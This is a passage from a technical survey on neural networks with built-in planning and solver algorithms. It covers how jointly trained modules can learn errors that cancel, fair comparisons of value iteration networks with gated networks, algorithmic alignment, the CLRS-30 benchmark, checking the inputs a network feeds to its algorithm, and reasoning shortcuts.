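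A better planner, SARSOP, which takes future uncertainty into account, reached the goal every time on the same problem with separately trained models, but it sometimes needed more than five minutes to solve a problem. In the hardest task, a system without joint training that added newly seen obstacles to its map and replanned reached the goal in 89.6% of trials, compared with 76.6% for the other separately trained system, though it collided in 7.0%.

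### Errors that cancel

The high penalty for standing still was not part of the real task, but it offset the planner's false assumption. This is an example of compensation, in which a module learns an inaccurate output that cancels an error elsewhere in the system.

Suppose a robot is 4 metres along a corridor and has to stop at a door 10 metres along it. The localizer adds 2 metres to every position, and the map also places the door 2 metres too far along. The planner subtracts the estimated position from the door's position:

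| Localizer | Map | Planned distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (6 m) | Biased (12 m) | 6 m | Stops at the door |
| Correct (4 m) | Biased (12 m) | 8 m | Goes 2 m too far |
| Biased (6 m) | Correct (10 m) | 4 m | Stops 2 m short |

An engineer who replaces either module with a perfect one makes the robot worse.

Joint training can produce such a pair by itself. Let $b_x$ be the localizer's bias and $b_m$ the map's. The robot misses the door by $b_m - b_x$, so the loss and its slopes are

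$$L = \tfrac12\,(b_m - b_x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_m} = b_m - b_x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_x} = -(b_m - b_x)$$

If training starts with a correct map and a localizer bias of 2 metres, gradient descent changes both biases by equal amounts in opposite directions. It stops when both are 1 metre. The actions are then perfect, but the map is now wrong.

Karkus, Ma and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. A robot must move right past a puddle before turning down, but each move fails with probability 0.4 and leaves it where it was. The planner uses only the filter's most likely position. After one attempt to move right, that position is one step to the right, so the planner sends the robot down, often into the puddle. Joint training raised the filter's failure probability above 0.5, so the most likely position after one attempt was still the starting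 point, and the robot tried to move right again before going down.

Their results for the four-module system also suggest that a module can come to depend on the modules it trained with. One local controller, which had trained with known positions, reached the goal in 66.0% of trials with a separately trained filter and planner, and in 96.4% with a jointly trained pair. A second controller, which had trained alongside separately trained modules, reached it in 76.6% of trials with such modules but only 70.2% with the jointly trained pair. The paper does not discuss this reversal, but one would expect it if the second controller had learned to correct for errors that the jointly trained pair did not make.

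### When better predictions give worse control

Training modules separately can improve one module without improving the whole system. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied systems that train a model to predict the next state and then use it for control. They found that better one-step predictions did not always go with better control. They call this objective mismatch, because training optimizes one measure in the hope of improving another.

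Suppose one model of a car is wrong by 1 centimetre at every step. A second model is wrong by 0.1 centimetres, except at one step in 10,000, on the sharpest bend, where it is wrong by 50 centimetres. The second model has the lower mean squared error, about 0.26 compared with 1, but the car may leave the road if its controller relies on that model in the bend.

A planner may also choose actions for which its model is wrong. MuZero's policy prior reduces this risk. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, which is a lower bound on the expected reward. Its practical algorithm, only loosely based on that bound, was competitive with earlier methods and did better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

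Accuracy can still be useful for control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning a model from single steps is optimal in one theoretical setting.

In driving, a standard prediction loss penalizes an error about a distant car as much as the same error about a car that is about to cut in. To correct this, *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) trains a prediction network through a planner and a controller. The planner scores candidate trajectories and penalizes those that come close to the predicted positions of other vehicles. A relaxation makes the planner's choice differentiable, and the controller, a differentiable MPC, refines the chosen trajectory. A prediction error that hardly changes the collision penalty gets almost no gradient through the planner and controller.

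The prediction network was the main learned module, though some experiments also trained the cost weights. On recorded city driving from the nuScenes dataset, training for the final objective made the predictions up to 15% more effective for decision-making and did better than a hand-designed loss that gave more weight to predictions that mattered for planning. The task was easier than real driving because the network predicted only the nearest vehicle, while the planner received the true future positions of the others. The recorded traffic also could not react to the car during training.

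### Keeping each module's meaning

Builders use three main methods to train modules jointly while keeping each one doing its intended job. They train the modules separately first, introduce joint training in stages, and add auxiliary losses, which are extra penalties for errors in intermediate outputs, such as a difference between the localizer's output and the true position.

In the corridor, adding $\tfrac12\lambda b_x^2$ to the loss removes the false solutions, because for any positive $\lambda$ the loss is lowest only when both biases are zero. Karkus, Ma and colleagues used the other two remedies in their 2019 navigation system. They first trained the vision network on correct obstacle labels. They then trained the filter and planner, first with a known starting position and then with an unknown one, before connecting the camera. *DiffStack* combines separate losses for prediction, planning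 and control.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, extend joint training from the planner to the car's movement. Most end-to-end driving systems are trained only as far as the planned trajectory, which a hand-tuned controller then follows. In their system, DIVA, a learned controller produces throttle, brake and steering commands, and a differentiable vehicle model calculates how the car will move. The loss compares this movement with an expert's.

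Several parts of the design keep the planner's output from becoming a code that only the controller can interpret. The planner keeps its own loss, and a learned gate adjusts how much of the controller's gradient reaches the planner. In half of the training cases, the controller receives the correct route and speed instead of the planner's, so it cannot depend on the planner's usual errors. The researchers fitted the vehicle model to measured manoeuvres. They later corrected it using drives by the first controller they trained, because that controller used smooth, moderate commands that the original tests had hardly covered.

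DIVA scored 86.7 on the Bench2Drive driving benchmark, 3.3 points above a widely used earlier system. It also nearly halved the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. DIVA has a new controller as well as a new training method, so this comparison does not measure the effect of joint training alone.

In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) use all three remedies to control heating and cooling in a simulated house. One network predicts how the house will respond, and another chooses the control action. The conventional method trains the prediction network, freezes it and then trains the control network through it. Xu and colleagues instead wait until the prediction loss stops improving, then train both networks together. They keep the losses on one-step and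 longer predictions throughout.

If the prediction and control goals conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the control gradient. Suppose the prediction gradient is (1, 0) and the control gradient is (−2, 1). Following the control gradient would increase the prediction error, so the method removes that gradient's first component and uses (0, 1). A coefficient, tuned on validation results, sets how strongly the control goal affects the prediction network.

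The system keeps its planned temperatures inside the permitted range by a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. Joint training reduced the average margin at the first step by 31.0%, so the control goal did not ruin the short-term predictions. It also raised the median guaranteed probability of respecting the limits from 0 to 0.814. But in the stress test, both methods avoided all temperature violations once they used the margins.

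### What an auxiliary loss costs

An auxiliary loss costs nothing if all the modules can become correct. The builder has to make a trade when another module has an error that training cannot remove. Suppose the corridor map is permanently wrong by 2 metres. The best localizer bias is then

$$b_x = \frac{2}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the robot stops at the door, but its reported position is wrong by 2 metres. With $\lambda = 1$, the reported position and the stopping point are each wrong by 1 metre. With a very large $\lambda$, the reported position is accurate, but the robot goes almost 2 metres too far.

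Freezing a separately trained module preserves its meaning even more strictly. In the four-module system, freezing the vision network and training the other three modules together gave a success rate of 98.6%, compared with 99.4% when all four were trained together. Freezing had a larger effect on collisions, raising them from 0.2% to 4.0% of trials.

In *MIND-Stack*, Jahncke and Betz (2025) measured a similar trade-off with a small racing car that estimates its position from laser scans. They first trained the localizer on true positions, then retrained it to reduce the car's distance from its planned path. In simulation, this distance fell by an average of 45.6% across six tracks. On five of the tracks, the new loss did not include the position error. The retrained localizer might therefore no longer output the car's true position, so Jahncke and Betz kept an unaltered copy running alongside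 it.

On one track, they also tried leaving the localizer alone and training only the controller's two settings:

| Modules trained on the path error | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|
| None | 25.83 cm |
| Localizer | 23.25 cm |
| Controller | 22.67 cm |
| Both | 19.95 cm |

Adjusting two numbers in the controller worked about as well as retraining the whole localizer, and the position estimate could still be read as a position. Training both modules reduced the error by another 2.7 centimetres, though results from training only the controller varied by about that much between laps.

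Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends partly on how the builder will use the modules later. Karkus, Ma and colleagues accept that joint training makes their models less reusable. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a mismatch between the model's objective and the policy's is often acceptable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. In the corridor, a localizer that has learned to cancel one map's error will send the robot to the wrong place once someone corrects the map.

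## Testing whether the built-in algorithm improves reasoning and generalization

Networks with an embedded planner beat reactive networks on most of the tasks described so far, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The value iteration network (VIN) of 2016, for example, was much deeper than the reactive networks it was compared with and used the same weights in every layer of its planner. Depth and shared weights might have helped even if the layers had computed something other than values.

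### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares networks that differ only in the built-in algorithm. They train on the same data, have about the same number of weights and use the same computing time, and the researchers tune the baseline as carefully as their own design. The most informative baseline repeats a layer as many times as the planner does, but uses a general-purpose update with no planning rule. If this baseline performs as well as the planner, the repetition was useful but the algorithm was not needed.

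Researchers also have to train each network from several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a network to carry out breadth-first search, and six failed on certain large graphs. At that failure rate, an experiment with three seeds would miss the problem about 40% of the time, and with ten seeds about 5% of the time.

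The choice of test problems determines what kind of generalization the experiment measures. Suppose a robot has learned to navigate buildings with 20 rooms. A new 20-room building tests generalization to new instances, and success there shows that the robot has not just memorized its training maps. A 200-room building tests generalization to larger instances, and success shows that the robot's procedure keeps working when it has to run for longer. A building with one-way doors, which were absent from training, tests generalization to new rules. Of the three, only success with new rules comes close to what people usually mean by abstraction.

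An engineer can make an ordinary planner handle one-way doors by editing its list of allowed moves. Wei and AbdAlmageed's hand-written planner switched from stacking blocks to delivering packages in the same way. Because a person supplies the new rules, these results are not evidence that the network can work them out.

### Value iteration against a general-purpose update

Tamar and colleagues compared a VIN, which applies the same kernels in every update, with a version that had separate weights for each update. On 16×16 grids, separate weights lowered the success rate from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with only 20% of it. Tamar and colleagues explain that separate weights give the network much more to learn. Sharing weights therefore reduces the data needed, but any recurrent network shares its weights, so the test does not show that value iteration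 is the right computation to repeat.

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether the built-in algorithm helps. They kept the VIN's grid and repeated convolutions but replaced its value update with an LSTM update. Each cell of the maze has a memory, and learned gates control how much of it each update overwrites. The update does not take the maximum over actions, and nothing in it has to represent a value.

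The comparison was fairer than most. Lee and colleagues gave the two networks about the same number of weights and tried the same 25 combinations of kernel size and number of updates on each. They used three kinds of movement: steps in four directions, steps in eight directions, and a robot that can only drive forward or turn on the spot. The figures below are for new 15×15 mazes and give the share of starting positions from which each network found a shortest path:

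| Training mazes | Four directions: VIN | Four directions: gated | Eight directions: VIN | Eight directions: gated | Turning robot: VIN | Turning robot: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The gated network outperformed the VIN in every comparison. Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in assumptions to help most when data were scarce, but with four movement directions, the gated network's lead grew from 2.6 percentage points with 100,000 training mazes to 7.5 with 10,000. This pattern is less general than their summary suggests, because the lead shrank from 1.0 point to 0.5 for the turning robot with the same reduction in data. Even with four directions, the gated network's advantage shrank when measured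 by the ratio of failure rates. The VIN failed more than ten times as often as the gated network with 100,000 mazes, but only about four times as often with 10,000.

The VIN's lower scores have two possible explanations. Its built-in assumptions may not help a network generalize, or they may help but make the network so hard to train that the benefit is lost. Lee and colleagues say their results fit both.

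They do have good evidence that VINs are hard to train. In seven runs with 20 updates on the four-direction mazes, the VIN averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, while the gated network averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2. They also built a "Hyper-VIN", which predicts separate kernels for every cell from the map and can therefore represent value iteration exactly. It averaged only 75.1%, while value iteration, evidently also limited to 20 updates, scored 94.2%. Training therefore failed to find weights that would have made the Hyper-VIN perform better. We can't conclude from a VIN's poor score that value iteration is a bad procedure to build in, because the trained network may not be running it.

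With 100,000 training mazes and 20 updates, the VIN found shortest paths from 93.1% of positions in the mazes it had trained on and 94.3% of positions in new ones. The gated network scored 99.7% on both. The VIN did no worse on new mazes, so its weakness was in fitting the training data. Difficulty in training could cause this, and so could the fixed kernels, which cannot represent a wall directly.

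Kernel size also affected the result. The gated network did best with large kernels, and an 11×11 kernel carries information five cells per update, compared with one for a 3×3 kernel. When both networks had 3×3 kernels, the gated network still scored higher with four directions (97.6% to 93.4%), but the VIN scored higher with the turning robot (98.4% to 96.4%).

Lee and colleagues conclude that a good planning network does not need the VIN's built-in assumptions. In their workshop paper, *LSTM Iteration Networks*, they also argue that such networks need not strictly resemble path-finding algorithms. The evidence supports them for small mazes. However, they trained a separate network for each maze size and each kind of movement, so their experiments test generalization only to new mazes of the same size and kind of movement.

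### Longer routes and uncertain maps

The gated network's general-purpose update loses its advantage on long routes. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the gated network with the Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), whose kernels depend on the map around each cell. On 35×35 mazes with paths of up to 100 moves, the gated network succeeded in 95.7% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the original VIN. On paths of 100 to 200 moves, the gated network succeeded in only 0.4% of cases, while DT-VIN succeeded in 99.99%.

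DT-VIN is closer to true value iteration than the original VIN, so this result favours building in the algorithm. All the networks trained on the same 25,000 mazes of each size, and the researchers used three seeds and tuned the older networks' kernel sizes. But DT-VIN also had the extra losses at intermediate layers, which use the length of the shortest path. The researchers varied these losses only in versions of DT-VIN, so a gated network trained with them might also have handled long routes. On the 100×100 mazes, DT-VIN had 5,000 layers, while the gated network was limited to 600 because the graphics processor ran out of memory.

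These tests also used mazes the same size as the training mazes. MVProp's results are better evidence of generalization to larger instances, because it worked on maps much larger than those it was trained on.

*Learning to plan with uncertain topological maps* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) tested a looser kind of built-in structure. A simulated robot first explores an unfamiliar building and records it as a graph whose nodes are places. For every pair of places, the graph has a distance and an estimated probability that the robot can travel directly between them. Some of these estimates are wrong, so a planner that treats them as correct may choose a blocked route or miss a doorway.

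With a correct graph, the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest routes. Each node $i$ stores the length $b_i$ of the shortest known route to the goal, and the algorithm repeatedly checks whether going through a neighbour $j$ would be shorter:

$$b_i \leftarrow \min(b_i,\ b_j + d_{ij})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. The planner of Beeching and colleagues is a graph neural network, which updates the state of each node from the states of other nodes. It goes through the neighbours one at a time, like Bellman-Ford, but a recurrent unit takes the place of the minimum. With suitable weights the network could carry out Bellman-Ford exactly, though training is free to find something else. The training labels were shortest routes that Dijkstra's algorithm had found on the correct graphs.

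In buildings it had not seen, the network chose the correct next place 26.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the better of two versions of Dijkstra's algorithm run on the uncertain graph. These accuracies are low, but the robot could replan as it moved. Together with a policy for local movement, the network's plans brought the robot to its goal in 98.3% of trials, compared with 70.7% for Dijkstra's algorithm.

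When both planners received the correct connections, Dijkstra's algorithm always found the shortest path, while a network trained on such graphs found it 92.1% of the time. The learned planner's advantage therefore came from judging which connections were real. Most of that advantage came from patterns in the probabilities, since a network without the images still scored 25.1%. Both versions of Dijkstra's algorithm used the uncorrected probabilities, so the algorithm might have done as well as the learned planner if a network had corrected them first.

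To test the built-in structure, Beeching and colleagues compared their planner with a standard graph network that lacked the recurrent unit. The standard network was much less accurate. It hardly improved as the number of training graphs rose from 8,000 to 74,000, while the structured network kept improving. The structure therefore mattered most here when data were plentiful, although built-in assumptions are usually said to help most when data are scarce.

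### Algorithmic alignment

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) offer a theory of when structure helps. Several kinds of network can represent the same functions but need very different amounts of data to learn them. The researchers explain this difference by algorithmic alignment, which means that a network learns a task easily if its modules match the steps of an algorithm that solves the task and each step is easy to learn.

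To make this exact, suppose a network has $n$ modules, and that it would solve the task if module $i$ computed the function $f_i$. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of examples needed to learn $f_i$ to a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. The network aligns with the task at level $M$ if

$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \le M$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. In a graph network that learns shortest paths, a module only has to learn to add a distance and take a minimum, because the network's structure already loops over nodes and rounds. An ordinary network that receives the whole graph as one list of numbers also has to learn the loop, which makes $C$ very large.

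In one experiment, networks were trained to compute the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. An ordinary network was right on 9% of the test cases. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the same network was right every time, because the answer was then just the last value minus the first. In another task, a shortest-path problem with unknown costs, only graph networks with at least four rounds of updates generalized well. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised a four-round network's accuracy by 23%, but a network that could not compare pairs of objects improved by only 0.2%.

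Xu and colleagues also prove that good alignment reduces the number of examples needed. The proof assumes that the modules learn one after another, with correct labels for each intermediate step, whereas end-to-end training provides only the final answer. It also assumes that the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, so it covers new instances but not larger ones. A well-aligned network could still be hard to train from final answers alone, as the Hyper-VIN seems to be.

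*Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) credits this theory with making graph networks the main tool for teaching algorithms to neural networks. Graph networks match dynamic programming, a family of methods, including Bellman-Ford and value iteration, that build the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. As the theory also predicts, graph networks did badly at finding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, a problem with no known fast algorithm. A network that Xu and colleagues built to check every subset was right 98% of the time, but the number of subsets it has to check doubles with each extra number.

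### Thirty textbook algorithms

Neural algorithmic reasoning is research on teaching known algorithms to networks, and its standard benchmark is CLRS-30. As *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) explains, the benchmark takes 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and tests networks on much larger problems than they were trained on. The training problems have at most 16 items, such as numbers to sort or nodes in a graph, and the test problems have 64. The benchmark also supplies the algorithm's correct intermediate states, called "hints". Most of these networks have no built-in solver, so the benchmark measures how well a network can learn a procedure and how much its structure helps.

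*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average score of 96.64%, among the best so far. Its network keeps a state for each pair of items instead of each item, following the Floyd-Warshall shortest-path algorithm. For each pair $(i,k)$ and each possible stop $j$, that algorithm checks whether travelling from $i$ to $j$ and then to $k$ is shorter than the best route found so far. FloydNet combines the states of $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ in the same pattern, but learns how to combine them and how much weight to give each stop.

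This one pattern worked well on most of the 30 tasks, including sorting and string problems, so a structure borrowed from one algorithm can help with many others. In the configurations Yu and colleagues tested, training without hints gave better results on most tasks and on problems with up to 256 items, possibly because the hints follow the textbook's order of steps, while FloydNet updates all pairs at once.

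*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04% over three seeds with a similar pair-based network and no hints. This is close to FloydNet's average, but ten of FloydNet's 30 scores came from runs with hints, and the new network scores 2.2 percentage points higher than FloydNet's runs without hints. A higher figure of 97.98% depends on using a different setting for some tasks, and Mohsenvand chose some of those settings after seeing results.

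Mohsenvand's main argument is that the smooth choices used here and in the relaxation methods can be almost firm in training but spread their weight over many candidates on large problems. Suppose a network uses a softmax to pick the best candidate. If that candidate's score is 5 units above all the others, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 candidates but only 3.5% among 4,096.

In Mohsenvand's experiments, a network trained with a smooth count on sets of at most 16 items found the largest of 4,096 items only 42% of the time. When Mohsenvand kept the same weights but replaced the smooth count with an exact one, the network was right at least 99.96% of the time, even on sets of 16,384 items. The network had learned the right comparisons, and the smooth count caused the errors. Designers of embedded algorithms should therefore test the exact version of a relaxed step after training, especially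 if the deployed system will face larger problems than it was trained on.

A high average can also hide failures on unusual problems. In the experiment on breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node one step at a time, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained networks on graphs of up to 16 nodes, almost all at most five steps deep. On chains of tightly connected groups with up to 1,024 nodes, six of the 23 networks began correctly but then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got there. All six had matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs.

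The networks failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. Depth alone did not cause the failures, because all 23 networks solved mazes hundreds of steps deep. Each node's number of neighbours was an input, and unusually high values gradually pushed the network's internal state out of its normal range. Removing this input, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set, fixed all the failures. The benchmark had no test set that was both deep and dense, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking the range of every input as well as testing on deep graphs. An ordinary breadth-first search has no learned state that could drift this way, which is a strong reason to build in the exact step when the designer knows it.

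A network may also reach the right answer without following the algorithm. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi report that Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) could often read the sorted list from the internal states of the CLRS baseline for insertion sort before the algorithm would have finished. Such a shortcut can work on lists of the training length but fail on longer ones. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports strong generalization to longer lists when a network learns the correct rule for moving from one discrete state to the next, and asks how much of an algorithm designers must build in to get this result reliably.

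CLRS-30 tests networks on larger instances of algorithms they have already trained on, so it doesn't test whether they can handle new algorithms. Mohsenvand also trained a single network on all 30 tasks. It averaged 97.20%, but it too was tested only on tasks it had trained on.

### When to call an ordinary solver instead

A network can also write out a problem, pass it to an ordinary solver and use the answer. The developer can then use the best existing software and replace it later without retraining the network. But no gradient passes through the solver, so the network has to learn to write correct inputs in some other way.

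For example, Mohsenvand attached a pair-based layer to a 7-billion-parameter language model that read statements about family relations, such as who is whose mother. The layer learned to chain these statements together from yes-or-no answers, training on contexts of at most 16 statements. It then answered every question about ancestors correctly in contexts of 1,000 statements, while the language model alone was right 44% of the time. Gradients are useful here only because the layer had to find the rule from examples. A developer who already knows that a parent's parent is an ancestor could do the same chaining with a few lines of ordinary code.

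On CLUTRR, a harder benchmark of short stories about families, the layer raised the same language model's score from 33.3% to 64.6%. The best of the large commercial-scale reasoning models in the comparison scored 73.2%, but it differs in size, training and design, so its higher score is little evidence about whether built-in structure helps. When the layer received the correct relations instead of the text, it solved every story with five to ten relations, so most of its errors on the text must have come from misreading the stories.

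Labels for the solver's inputs are very valuable when misread inputs are the main limit on accuracy. In visual Sudoku, for example, a classifier that read 99.2% of digits correctly read only about 74.7% of whole boards without error. Raising digit accuracy to 99.9% would raise the share of boards read correctly to about 96%. Labels correct each digit separately, whereas an end-to-end loss can correct a digit only through the solver. The Mars experiment fits this reasoning, since the planner with a label-trained obstacle classifier beat the end-to-end VIN.

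Gradients through the solver help more when the solver's inputs can't be labeled. Neuro-algorithmic policies, for example, learned cell costs from an expert's routes alone. Gradients can also help when some input errors matter much more than others, as in the traffic predictions of *DiffStack*, or when the solver is too simple for the task. In the navigation experiments of Karkus, Ma and colleagues, joint training let a crude but fast planner do almost as well as the much slower SARSOP, but produced an inaccurate transition model.

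A developer can find out which case applies with fairly little computation, first by running an ordinary solver on correct inputs for a few hundred typical problems. If it fails, the problem lies in the solver or the task description, and better perception will not help. If it succeeds, the developer can then train a network to predict the inputs, using whatever labels exist, and run the solver on its predictions. Calling the solver one or more times on every training example is worth the extra computation only if this result falls well short of the one with correct inputs.

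## Inspecting a network that contains an algorithm

Some developers embed an algorithm even where it does not improve accuracy, because they expect it to make the network easier to understand. According to *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, "explicit cost and dynamics components can be extracted and analyzed on their own". Hartmann and Naghizadeh write that a failure in a driving policy with such a controller can be "traced back to the constraints, the cost function, or the targets".

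Both claims hold for the step from the algorithm's inputs to its output. Given the costs, dynamics and constraints, an engineer can rerun the solver, get the same plan and see why it scored better than another. The encoder that produced those inputs is still an ordinary neural network. If a car drives too far left because its target position was wrong, the engineer can trace the error to that target but can't tell from the design why the encoder produced it.

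Even the readable part can be large. For each of the ten steps in the plan, Hartmann and Naghizadeh's network supplies four targets, six cost weights and one overall weight. That makes 110 numbers per decision, with a new set every tenth of a second.

A network's design guarantees less about what it computes when training also adjusts weights inside the algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call an interpretation "generic" if it follows from the network's structure and fits any setting of the weights, and "specific" if it explains what the trained weights compute. A value iteration network (VIN) has a generic interpretation as a planner, but its trained kernels need not match any real move. A controller with a hand-written solver avoids this problem because training changes only the numbers that go into the solver.

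Zhang and colleagues propose starting from weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly, then limiting how much training can change them. They apply this to classifying textures, so their work is not yet evidence about planners.

### An inspection procedure

A developer can check what the algorithm inputs mean in five steps:

1. List every algorithm input, with its unit, and note whether it is fixed after training or changes with the observation.
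2. Compare the inputs with the truth. A simulator can supply true positions and masses. For photographs, the developer needs labelled examples kept out of training.
3. Change one input at a time, after writing down what the algorithm should do in response. Then change the scene and check that the right input responds.
4. Look for paths that bypass the algorithm. One test is to give the reader the algorithm's result from a different scene. If the actions hardly change, the reader is not using the result.
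5. Repeat the checks on networks trained from other random seeds, and on data unlike the training data.

A network with a hand-written solver can easily pass a test that changes the solver's inputs directly. In the one-step controller from the section on model predictive control, raising the goal weight always moves the robot closer to the target, whatever the encoder does. Changing the scene also tests the encoder. If someone moves the goal in the camera image, the target should move with it and the effort weight should stay the same.

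Bypasses are common because they often improve performance. If the module that reads the plan also receives the camera image, as in the network of Karkus, Hsu and Lee, a correct plan does not prove that the action came from it.

If networks trained from different seeds perform equally well but compute different values for an input to the algorithm, the training data do not determine that input. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong value.

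### Different inputs, identical behaviour

Algorithm inputs are identifiable if the observed behaviour allows only one setting of them. The one-step controller, whose move is $u^\star = q\,(g-x)/(q+r)$, shows how easily this fails. Three settings of the goal weight $q$, effort weight $r$ and target $g$ give the same move from position $x = 0$:

| Goal weight | Effort weight | Target | Move from 0 | Move from 0.5 |
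|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A second starting position rules out the target of 1.5. No recording of the robot's moves can distinguish the weights (3, 1) from (30, 10), because only the ratio of the weights affects the move. Fixing the sum of the weights, as Hartmann and Naghizadeh do, removes this ambiguity.

Learning the dynamics from the same actions adds a further ambiguity. If the motor has strength $b$, so that the next position is $x + bu$, the move becomes

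$$u^\star = \frac{qb}{qb^2+r}\,(g-x)$$

A controller with a motor strength of 1 and weights (3, 1) moves by $0.75\,(g-x)$. A second controller, whose model has half that motor strength and whose weights are (2.4, 1), makes the same move from every position. An engineer who read the second controller's inputs would wrongly conclude that the motor was weak. Comparing the model with the robot's actual movement would reveal the error, since the model predicts half the true distance.

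Limits on the controls also hide information. If the robot can move by at most 0.5 and the effort weight is 1, every goal weight of 1 or more gives the same move from position 0. Recordings of a machine driven at its limits therefore reveal little about its cost function.

An unidentifiable input can be wrong even when the loss is zero. This can happen when errors in a map and a localizer cancel, or when a model is only value-equivalent, as in MuZero. In the failed trials in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, by contrast, the learner still imitated the expert imperfectly, so the failure was visible in the remaining loss.

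Rewards leave even more freedom. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its "potential", and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over a whole path only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, provided that the potential is zero once the task has ended. This amount depends on the starting state but not on the actions, so the best policy stays the same. Designers can therefore use this technique, called potential-based reward shaping, to add hints during training.

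A correct policy can therefore come from a misleading table of rewards. In the corridor of five cells, the goal in cell 5 is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9. If cell 3 has a potential of 1 and the other cells have 0, the robot receives a bonus of 0.9 for entering cell 3 and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. An engineer might mistake cell 3 for a second goal, although the robot still heads for cell 5 as before. If the engineer deletes the bonus but keeps the penalty, the trip from cell 1 to the goal is worth 0.656 − 0.81 = −0.154, and the robot does better by staying in cells 1 and 2.

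Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Without further assumptions, it has no unique answer. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert. Methods for this problem therefore need a way to choose among the possible rewards. The neuro-algorithmic policies of Vlastelica and colleagues use a margin, which requires training to give the expert's route a clearly lower total cost than the others. The margin rules out a map of equal costs, but many different maps still satisfy it.

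### Reasoning shortcuts

Wrong inputs can also give right answers when the algorithm is a set of logical rules. Suppose a network labels two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a fixed exclusive-or rule answers "yes" if the two labels differ. If the network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, every answer is still correct.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such errors in neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a network extracts concepts from an input and fixed rules infer the answer from them. A reasoning shortcut gets the concepts wrong but still fits the training answers as well as possible. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that standard gradient-based training cannot escape a shortcut, because the network already fits the answers as well as it can.

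Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for tasks in which the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. Let $g$ be the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. The network gets every training answer right if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Every function $\alpha$ that satisfies this condition is a shortcut, except the correct one. In one of their test tasks, the input is three bits and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Each of the eight possible inputs has the same answer as three others, so $\alpha$ can map it to any of these four without changing the answer. There are therefore $4^8 = 65{,}536$ functions that score perfectly, and only one is correct.

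They trained three kinds of predictor on data that covered every combination of concepts. DeepProbLog infers the answer with probabilistic logic. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The Semantic Loss penalizes a network during training if its concepts and answer break the rules. Among the networks that fitted the data almost perfectly, every one trained on the three-bit task had learned a shortcut. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, 96.7% of those trained with DeepProbLog had learned one, as had 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

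The rate fell to zero on both tasks when the researchers forced the networks to extract each concept separately. One way is to apply the same small network to every digit. It then has to label a 3 correctly, because 3 + 3 must equal 6. On the three-bit task, such a network cannot invert the bits, because three inversions change the answer. It could still invert them in the two-bit example, since two inversions cancel.

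Separate extraction was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another version of the addition task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could swap even digits for odd ones and get every sum right. For example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12. The researchers tried three remedies:

- A reconstruction loss trains the network to redraw the image from its concepts, so that different digits cannot share a label.
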